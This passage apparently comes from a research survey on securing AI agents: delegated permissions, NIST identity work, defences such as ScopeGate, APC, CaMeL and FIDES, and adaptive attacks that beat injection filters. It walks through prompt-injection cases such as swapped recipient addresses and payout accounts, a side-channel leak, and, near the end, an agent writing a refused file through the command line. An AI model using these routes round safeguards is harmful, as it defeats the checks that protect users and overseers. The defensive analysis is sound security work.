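The manager's agent may read files and add calendar entries. If the searching sub-agent's role allows reading files and searching the web, the sub-agent may only read files, because that is the only action in both sets. A sub-agent also inherits every ban that applied to its parent, in addition to any of its own. Software outside the model calculates these permissions, so an agent cannot gain wider ones by persuasion.

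Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do never grows along such a chain, as long as each sub-agent also inherits its parent's running total against a fixed damage budget. In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, the software allowed or refused every request as intended. But the rule does not guarantee that authority shrinks, because a sub-agent whose role allows everything its parent may do receives all of its parent's authority.

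### Old failures in new systems

NIST's work on agent identity starts from the view that most of the necessary standards already exist. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply those standards to agents. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that early users of agents were repeating mistakes that identity specialists had fought for decades.

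The first mistake is *credential sharing*, as when the manager gives her agent her password. Running the agent on her computer under her own account has much the same effect. The second is *long-lived keys*. Developers often give an agent an API key, a string of characters that gives any program that sends it access to a service, and leave the key in configuration files and logs. The key may stay valid for years even if the agent runs for only a few minutes. The third is *broad scopes*, which companies grant because narrow ones take effort to define. Agents make this riskier because they may try many routes to a goal and use whatever access they find along the way. The fourth is asking people for approval so often that they stop reading the requests.

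NIST is right that the first three have known remedies, and the bakery example uses most of them. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. But the older practices do not show how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, a question posed in the February paper. The programmer of a payroll program can list the files it opens, but the manager's agent may discover halfway through its task that the bakery's invoices are in a folder nobody mentioned. Somebody then has to widen its access or let the task fail.

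NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies that answered a separate NIST request broadly agreed that its existing digital identity guidelines are a foundation but incomplete for agents.

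Proposals differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would check this evidence again at every critical operation, so an altered agent would lose its access. The digital identity company SpruceID told NIST that identity should persist and only permissions should be short-lived, so that an auditor can follow one agent over time. A firm could combine the two approaches by keeping a permanent record of who owns the agent and issuing new credentials for each run.

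Inside one organisation, the fifth assumption can hold if people do the necessary work. It is much weaker between organisations. If a customer shares her password with an agent, an online shop may be unable to tell the two apart, and NIST acknowledges that companies have little or no control over the identity of their customers' agents. Its project will begin with agents inside enterprises and leave out agents from untrusted sources, which were the main concern of mobile agent research. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government lacks a unified identity system for agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

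Whoever is answerable for an agent's action may not have intended it. Once Anthropic had found the false murder tip in its logs, it was clear which company had to explain it, but no person had decided to send it. Chess had warned about this problem with mobile code. Investigators can use a good log to identify who has to repair the damage and change the system, but not to establish what anyone intended.

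### Correct permission, wrong action

Several commenters on NIST's post thought it stopped too early. One wrote that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another pointed out that an agent can drift from what its user wanted even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. This is the confused deputy problem, and it directly contradicts the sixth assumption.

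Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for the problem in three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined what specific versions of their public code do after a model requests a tool call and before the tool runs.

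All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, and the Stripe toolkit can also use a key with restricted rights. By default, though, none checks whether the values in a call are permitted. If an agent has a refund tool, the model supplies the amount and the recipient, and the software at most checks their format, so an attacker's account number would pass. Developers can add a stricter check or require human approval, but they have to know that the default checks don't cover this.

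To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated shop with LangChain and gave it a fixed model reply that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried out the change. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a control that checks each call in this order:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on approved lists.
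3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. An action that must not happen twice, such as a payment, needs a unique key from outside the model.
5. If any check fails or causes an error, the call does not run.

ScopeGate blocked the change because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also blocked all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to bypass it with tricks such as invisible characters and misspelled tool names. While writing this set, Mellafe Zuvic found a mistake in an earlier version. That version refused amounts above the ceiling, but the special value computers use for "not a number" passed the check because it never counts as greater than any ceiling. The fix was to require a proper number within the range.

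In a further test, a language model playing the attacker learned why each call had failed and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate calls. If it wrongly blocked one in four, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic designed both ScopeGate and the tests, and describes the results as evidence about these particular attacks only.

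The audit supports the readers' objection, since permission to use a payment tool is very little evidence that a payment is proper. But it also shows that a narrower permission can capture part of the user's purpose. The permission to change the payout account was too broad, and limiting it to a list of specified accounts would have stopped the theft.

This works best when an operator can list the right values in advance and the list comes from a source the model cannot influence. If the accounting firm let an agent add new suppliers to the approved list from incoming mail, a stranger could get onto the list first and ask for money later. The published procedure also checks each value separately, so if the firm permits all its clients' files as attachments and all its clients' addresses as recipients, the records agent could send one client's tax return to another.

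### Permissions that take earlier actions into account

ScopeGate checks each call separately, so it would not detect a harmful combination of permitted calls. Muruaga's system, the *Agentic Principal Chain* (APC), keeps a history of the session outside the model and blocks any action that would complete a prohibited combination, such as reading a confidential file and then sending something outside the company. Some combinations need more than two actions. For example, an agent could read a file, copy its contents into a new one and send that to an internal account without completing any prohibited pair.

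APC also tries to check the purpose itself. Before the session starts, whoever begins it declares the task and lists the actions and resources that belong to that task. APC can then refuse an action that the agent has permission to take but is unrelated to the declared task.

Muruaga tested this on two public benchmarks, without needing a model to fall for an attack. In AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that CAISI had also used, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, for 609 combinations of a task and an attack. InjecAgent supplied 1,054 prepared cases, and Muruaga checked whether APC blocked the attacker's call in each. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

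| Test | Attack | Without APC | With APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | A single harmful action | 100% | 60.4% |

The last row is the most important for the sixth assumption. In these cases the agent took one action it had permission for, and nothing earlier in the session made that action suspicious. Muruaga states that APC does not check whether a single authorised action is the right one. Checks on values, like ScopeGate's, could stop some of these attacks.

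Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded despite APC, 12 created a calendar event while the agent was working on a task that also involved a write action. APC sorts tools into broad types such as "read" and "write", so the attacker's event was of the same type as the user's task. Narrower types would help, but at some point the only difference between a proper and an improper action is who wanted it.

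Blocking every attack depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. Muruaga wrote these lists for published benchmarks, whose attacks are known in advance.

Such a ban would also stop the agent from sending a tax return to the tax office, so APC lifts the ban on a pair of actions when the declared task explicitly requires both. But this also removes the ban in a session where a stranger's email might change the recipient, so the firm would need a separate check on the address.

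APC starts a new history each session, so an attack can also spread over two sessions. In one of Muruaga's own tests, APC allowed an agent to read the data in one session and send it in another. For the same reason, APC would not stop the mail agent from using the false auditor's address in January after saving it in October.

These protections make agents less likely to complete their users' tasks. In tests of 949 combinations of tasks and attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused everything that needed approval. The drop was largest in the simulated bank, from 68.8% to 50%. Allowing for human approval reduced the average drop to 8.6 points.

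### Asking a person

If no rule can capture what the user wants, it seems natural for the agent to ask. The manager knows whether a supplier should receive the bakery's tax return, and if she approves sending it, the firm can hold her responsible.

The difficulty is the number of requests. Suppose the agent asks for approval 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a working year, and five of the year's requests result from attacks. The manager has to refuse one request in 2,000. If she takes two minutes to check each one properly, she spends 80 minutes a day checking, which may be more time than the agent saves her. After a few weeks of harmless requests, she will probably click "allow" without reading.

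Attackers already exploit this habit with ordinary logins by sending a person repeated confirmation requests until the person approves one to make them stop. NIST expects agents that ask too often to train users to respond the same way, so the record would show approvals that did not reflect real consent. The comparison is plausible, but NIST does not report how often people approve agents' requests.

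Such a rate would be hard to interpret anyway. If 99% of requests are harmless, a careful manager will approve 99% of them, and a careless one will usually approve about as many. A better experiment would hide harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse. Muruaga simulated the approvals, so those tests do not measure this. Approval recovered 5.3 points, which shows how much useful work depends on it, but not whether a real person would have stopped an attack.

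A system can at least ask less often. APC gives each action an impact score,

*I* = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × reach + *w*₃ × sensitivity,

where each factor lies between 0 and 1 and the company chooses the weights *w*. A person has to approve only actions above a threshold. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, emailing a tax return might score 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.82, and moving a message to a folder might score below 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the manager would see only the first. The score considers the action alone, unlike the ratio of trust to risk that Shi and colleagues propose, so a convincing email cannot lower it. But somebody still has to choose the numbers, and an attacker can look for harmful actions that score 0.59.

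APC also ties each approval to the exact action, its details and the session, and each approval can be used only once, so an agent cannot get approval for one payment and use it for another. This does not help if the manager never saw the important detail. When Invariant Labs tested Cursor, the confirmation window did not show the secret keys contained in the tool call. An approval tied to that call would have covered the keys too.

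NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" of actions at the start. This lets the manager make one decision while she has the whole task in mind. But if the agent finds something unexpected, it has to stop or ask again.

Attackers can also exploit questions to the user. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's server request missing information from the user during a task, and a malicious server could request a password. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information, but a user who provides her password anyway is once again sharing her login.

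### How often do designers limit authority?

Agents built for security work look for weaknesses in software, break into test systems, repair code and respond to intrusions, so one that exceeds its task can do serious damage. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents published between January 2023 and March 2026. They conclude that these agents can take action, but that designers have not yet limited their authority or made their actions auditable.

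In 88 of the papers, the language model both planned the work and carried it out. Only 13 described a separate layer that restricts, checks or filters what the agent does. Not all 13 limit an agent's authority. One is a benchmark for attacks on agents, and in another, a group of agents vote on one another's proposals to filter out unreliable ones.

The figure could also make the field look more careless than it is. Nie and colleagues counted only what each paper explicitly described, and they recorded sandboxes under a different heading. An agent confined to an isolated test network may need no further policy to be safe there. Most of these systems were also research prototypes, and a company may add controls before releasing one to customers.

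Still, a developer who turns such a prototype into a product will find few worked examples in this literature of how to limit an agent's authority. The default settings in LangChain and LlamaIndex do not add the missing check on each call either.

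## Can a system be secure if its model is not trusted?

The check that LangChain and LlamaIndex leave out by default would be ordinary code outside the model. Some designers rely on such code for nearly all of an agent's security. They assume an attacker can control the output of any model that has received outside text, and build the rest of the system so that this output can do little harm.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

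The simplest protection is a sandbox that limits the agent to certain files and network addresses, much as platforms confined visiting agents in the 1990s. If the accounting firm's mail agent runs in a sandbox that contains the mailbox but not the payroll, a stranger's email cannot make it read anyone's salary. If the sandbox also blocks every connection except to the mail server, the agent cannot upload a tax return to a website. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same injected text may do little in a tight sandbox but lead to theft if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

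A sandbox has to contain whatever the agent needs for its job, and an attacker can use those things too. The stranger's email made the mail agent send out tax returns using only the mailbox and the mail server. People can also weaken a sandbox. Deng and colleagues report that OpenClaw lets users turn sandboxing off, and that badly configured sandboxes frequently let confined sessions reach sensitive tools on the host computer.

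The firm can also forbid any agent from combining all three elements of the lethal trifecta. In 2025, Meta published a close variant of this rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which allows an agent no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Because the last property includes making changes, Meta's version also covers the email that makes an agent delete the tax office's letters. An agent that needs all three properties should work only under human supervision.

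Some developers let users remove one element for a particular task. According to the Forum, some agents have a "logged out" mode, in which they browse without the user's credentials and so have less private data to leak. Developers have also built systems that stop an agent from automatically opening any web address not already in a public index. This blocks an easily overlooked way to leak data, because an address containing a stolen tax return would not be in the index.

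The rule is easy to apply, but it excludes much of what people want from agents. An agent that answers clients' questions has to read their emails, look up their files and write back.

### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrives

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets one agent have all three elements and controls how data moves between them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it. The design builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models and show untrusted text to only one of them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts fit together.

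Suppose the manager asks her agent to send Bob, a client, the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which people outside the firm can edit.

1. A *privileged model* receives the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the notes, find Bob's address, find the name of the document, fetch the document, send it to the address.
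2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and labels their content with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. The interpreter stores this model's answer as the value of a variable, with the same labels as the notes. The privileged model never sees the answer.
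4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its values and their labels. The policy allows or refuses the call.
5. If the policy allows it, the interpreter sends the document.

CaMeL calls the labels capabilities. They record only where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's tickets give their holder the right to do something.

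The table compares CaMeL without policies to CaMeL with a policy when an attacker has changed the notes. The policy allows the agent to send a document only to people who may read it. Those people are listed in the document's sharing settings, which the attacker cannot edit.

| What the attacker writes in the notes | Program alone | Program and policy |
|---|---|---|
| An order to send all tax returns to a stranger | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
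| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The attacker gets the document | The interpreter refuses to send it |
| The name of a document that Bob may not read | Bob gets the wrong document | The interpreter refuses to send it |
| The name of another document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document | Bob gets the wrong document |

The order to send tax returns fails because the program has no step that looks for tax returns. The quarantined model may follow the order, but it can only return a strange value for Bob's address. Swapping the address is more dangerous because the program still runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it. Only the policy can stop this attack, by comparing the address with a list from another source. But the policy would also block a new address that Bob really had given at the meeting. It cannot distinguish a genuine new address from a false one, so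 somebody has to ask the manager.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) counts how often each protection matters in the banking part of AgentDojo, which combines 16 user tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack requires a tool call or file that would not appear in a program written for the user's task. In the other 47, the attacker could also use that program, so stopping the attack may depend on the policy.

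When CaMeL was then run with two models and its policies switched off, only five of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With the policies on, none of 588 did. These attacks came from the benchmark, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the 47 combinations that the program does not rule out.

Two of the five successes were in the group that the program should have stopped. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. An attacker who could edit the file could therefore choose the tools again. A program written in advance restricts an attacker only if its steps are specific.

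Software can also check such a program before any tool runs. CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches a call, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, and a standard checking tool searches these for violations. One of their rules is that no agent may cut a computer off from the network without approval from the incident response team. If some path omits the approval, the tool returns that path, and the privileged model rewrites the program. Rules can also cover a whole task, for example that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved. However, the method simplifies loops, so it can reject safe programs.

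Other researchers have adapted CaMeL to different kinds of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a single plan with loops and branches for what the agent may find on the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends it to systems of several agents.

### FIDES: hiding text from the model that plans

Writing the whole program in advance is impractical when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual loop of a model choosing one action at a time but hides some of the results from the model. Both FIDES and CaMeL use *information-flow control*, which means labelling data by source and secrecy and restricting where labelled data may go.

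In FIDES, each piece of data has a label with two parts. One states whether the data is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* is trusted only if both are, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If the manager, a partner and Bob may read Bob's accounts, and the manager, the partner and a trainee may read an internal memo, then only the manager and the partner may read a summary of both.

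In FIDES, when a tool returns text from a stranger, the harness stores it and shows the model only the name of a variable. The model can pass this variable to another tool without seeing what it contains. It can also request the text, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted. The two basic rules are that an action with consequences, such as a payment, requires a trusted conversation, and that information may go only to people allowed to read it.

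An agent can use a stranger's text without its planning model reading it. Suppose the manager asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The harness can give the emails to a quarantined model that may answer only "yes" or "no", and pass that answer to the planning model. A stranger who controls the answer can cause or prevent one calendar event but cannot add a new task. The accounting firm's mail agent could handle every message this way, with "bill", "junk", "urgent" and "other" as the only possible answers. A stranger could still get a message to the duty manager by making it look urgent, as with the rule-based agent.

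Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, not counting cases the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding text therefore prevented most of the attacks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL and FIDES are meant for agents that do many kinds of tasks, but many companies need an agent for only one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they look at which useful agents people can build safely today. They describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that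 text to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Write a request that triggers an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what a call contains, such as the text of an email |
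| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer | Get one document into the wrong group |
| Dual LLM | One model plans with variables, and another reads the data | Put a false value in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Put a false value in a variable |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Hide instructions in the data that remains |

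The last pattern protects against attacks by users rather than by third parties. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to obtain a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search. The harness then deletes the request, so the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

Map-reduce suits the accounting firm best. Suppose the manager wants to send the bookkeeper every file that contains one of this month's invoices. A model reads each file separately and outputs only whether it contains one. Malicious instructions in a file can cause it to be sent to the bookkeeper, but an attacker could achieve the same with a fake invoice.

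### Why not detect the attack?

Adding a warning to an ordinary agent's prompt, or a filter that recognises malicious text, is much simpler, but attackers can often get past such defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them, including special prompts, extra training, filters and hidden test questions. Most had near-zero reported attack success rates. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, training and human testers, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Several of the researchers also worked on CaMeL, but their results do not depend on any comparison with it.

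Attackers don't need to know which defence they face. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise an attack six times, telling it only how often each version had worked. They tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks but let 28% of the revised ones succeed. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the standard attacks with no defence, so a low attack success rate on that model is little evidence that the filter works.

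Filters also make agents less useful. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agents needed. Filters can still block careless attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining them with controls outside the model. But a filter works only if it recognises the attack, whereas CaMeL's interpreter blocks Bob's document from being sent to the wrong address even if the notes look harmless.

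### The cost in completed tasks

In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Garby and colleagues measured this loss on the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with the checks. With MiMo-v2.5, the rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. The margins of error are more than 20 points because there were few tasks, but a drop of about half with both models is hard to attribute to chance.

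Banking tasks are especially hard for such designs. In many of them, the agent has to pay a bill or follow instructions in a file, so the amount and the account number come from a source that anyone might have changed. Costa and colleagues found that in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with only 5% of its office tasks.

Microsoft has since reduced this drawback considerably. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES. Prudentia tells the model which rules apply to each tool and requires it to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions.

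The table gives their results for GPT-5 on all four parts of AgentDojo. The ordinary agent asks before every action with consequences, and the others ask only when an action would break a rule. The last column is the total number of requests to the user across all completed tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
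| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without any approvals. An unprotected agent that never asked for approval would complete about 72.3%, so the protection made almost no difference to task completion. This result depends heavily on the model, since with the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than FIDES.

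These figures are not directly comparable with CaMeL's 37.5%. They cover more kinds of task, and Kolluri and colleagues used policies from the earlier FIDES study that did not check the values in a tool call. Such a policy checks whether the decision to send Bob's document came from a trusted conversation. It did, because the manager asked for the document to be sent, so the agent could send it to the swapped address. FIDES can also require a trusted address, but the firm's agent could then no longer do some of the tasks that these policies allow.

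Prudentia also costs more to run. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, it used about 22,600 input tokens on average, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary agent with labels and policies, and the price of a task rose from about 0.4 to 3.9 US cents. The researchers had not tried to reduce the cost. They also assumed that users would approve every reasonable request, so the table does not show how carefully real people would check. If the manager vouches for an email without noticing a line that a stranger added, the agent will treat that line as trusted.

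In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the privileged model can mark a data source as acceptable when it writes the program, before it has seen any outside text. With GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

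Without this option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. These drops are a rough measure of how much completion depends on trusting the model's judgement about data, although the margins of error are again large.

Some designs outside the model reduce performance less than CaMeL does. Ma and colleagues, some of whom designed ROPE, found that Progent and ROPE each reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. Progent limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if it can trace the value back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the revised attacks still succeeded against Progent.

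### What the guarantees leave out

*False content.* Suppose the manager asks for a summary of a client's letters, and a stranger has added text to one of them that makes the quarantined model omit a deadline. The agent sends the summary to the right person and breaks no rule. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the model produce an empty summary. Their system could require every value in a message to come from a trusted source, but then the agent could not summarise strangers' letters at all. The payment file that defeated Randori is another example of false content. Garby and colleagues report that four separately built systems failed on the same few kinds of case, and they regard these failures as a limit of information-flow control itself.

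Such a system can still fail if its labels or policies are wrong. If the firm labels the meeting notes as trusted because they are on its own server, the interpreter will accept an address that an outsider typed into the notes. Software can also assign the wrong label. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the value as trusted from then on.

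An agent can reveal a secret through a side channel, without sending it to anyone. Suppose a program begins with two switches, A and B, both on and both labelled public.

1. If a client's balance is above $100,000, turn A off.
2. If A is on, turn B off.
3. If B is on, send an outsider an email.

If the balance is high, A is switched off, step 2 does nothing, and the email is sent. If the balance is low, B is switched off and no email is sent. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is high. CaMeL would block a program that sent the email directly in step 1, because that decision depends on a secret. But it labels a switch as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, nothing changes B, so B stays public and the interpreter allows the email.

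Garby and colleagues found another leak in the part of CaMeL that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can cause many runs could learn the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. FIDES does not claim to prevent such leaks. Its guarantee excludes anything an observer can infer from timing or the order of the agent's tool calls. The example with the switches is a limited threat in practice, because the privileged model would have to write such a program and strangers cannot send it instructions. The threat is greater if the privileged model is unreliable.

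Some tasks depend on what the agent reads, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list from a web page. Ma and colleagues found that these requests are the easiest to attack. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 87.5% of the standard attacks on them succeeded, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more specific request. Progent, ROPE and a third design, DRIFT, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. However, on many open-ended tasks Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, which also prevents the agent from carrying out much of the list.

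CaMeL and FIDES trust one model, the planner, as well as the user's request and the tool descriptions. Their guarantees therefore don't cover a poisoned tool description, or a planner that misunderstands the manager or works around a restriction when no attacker is involved.

Garby and colleagues can relax this assumption. They give computer-checked proofs that no program can leak secrets through the tools in their system, except through whether and when the program finishes. The proofs cover the same interpreter that runs their agent. A program that marks no data as trusted has to obey the policies even if an attacker fully controls the model that wrote it. This still requires the developer to label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. So a system can be secure without a trustworthy model in the sense that it will not break its stated rules, though it may still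 do the wrong thing while following them.

### Products and the lessons of operating systems

In 2026, shipped products use the simpler protections. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used agents in *Ring-0 by Default*, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that all five offer a sandbox on the user's computer. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub's Copilot Chat asks the user before running any tool that does more than read data. The Frontier Model Forum's June brief presents CaMeL as a design pattern that developers have devised.

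Li and colleagues compare LLM-based agents with operating systems. An operating system gives ordinary programs limited rights and reserves full control, known as "ring 0", for its core. An agent also manages files, programs and network connections, but it has no such internal division. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with all of the user's rights, whether the user or a web page prompted it. A sandbox reduces the whole agent's rights, but it does not separate text from a web page from the user's request.

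In one study, researchers looked for agent equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent, and 65 were missing, including resource limits and records that the agent cannot alter. Some researchers are trying to build such protections into the software that agents run on. AIOS is a kernel that allocates a computer's resources among agents, and AgentKernel is a proposal for the operating system to provide services that no agent can bypass.

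Li and colleagues tested whether security barriers in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI hold, but did not measure how often attackers get past them. All three systems accepted a forged entry in the saved record of an earlier session as a message from the user. Sub-agents received all the permissions of the agent that started them. When an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command line. Anderson's panel required in 1972 that a system always invoke its reference monitor, but the agent's check applied to only one of the tools that can write files. A sandbox around the whole agent would also cover the command line, but only for files that the sandbox protects.
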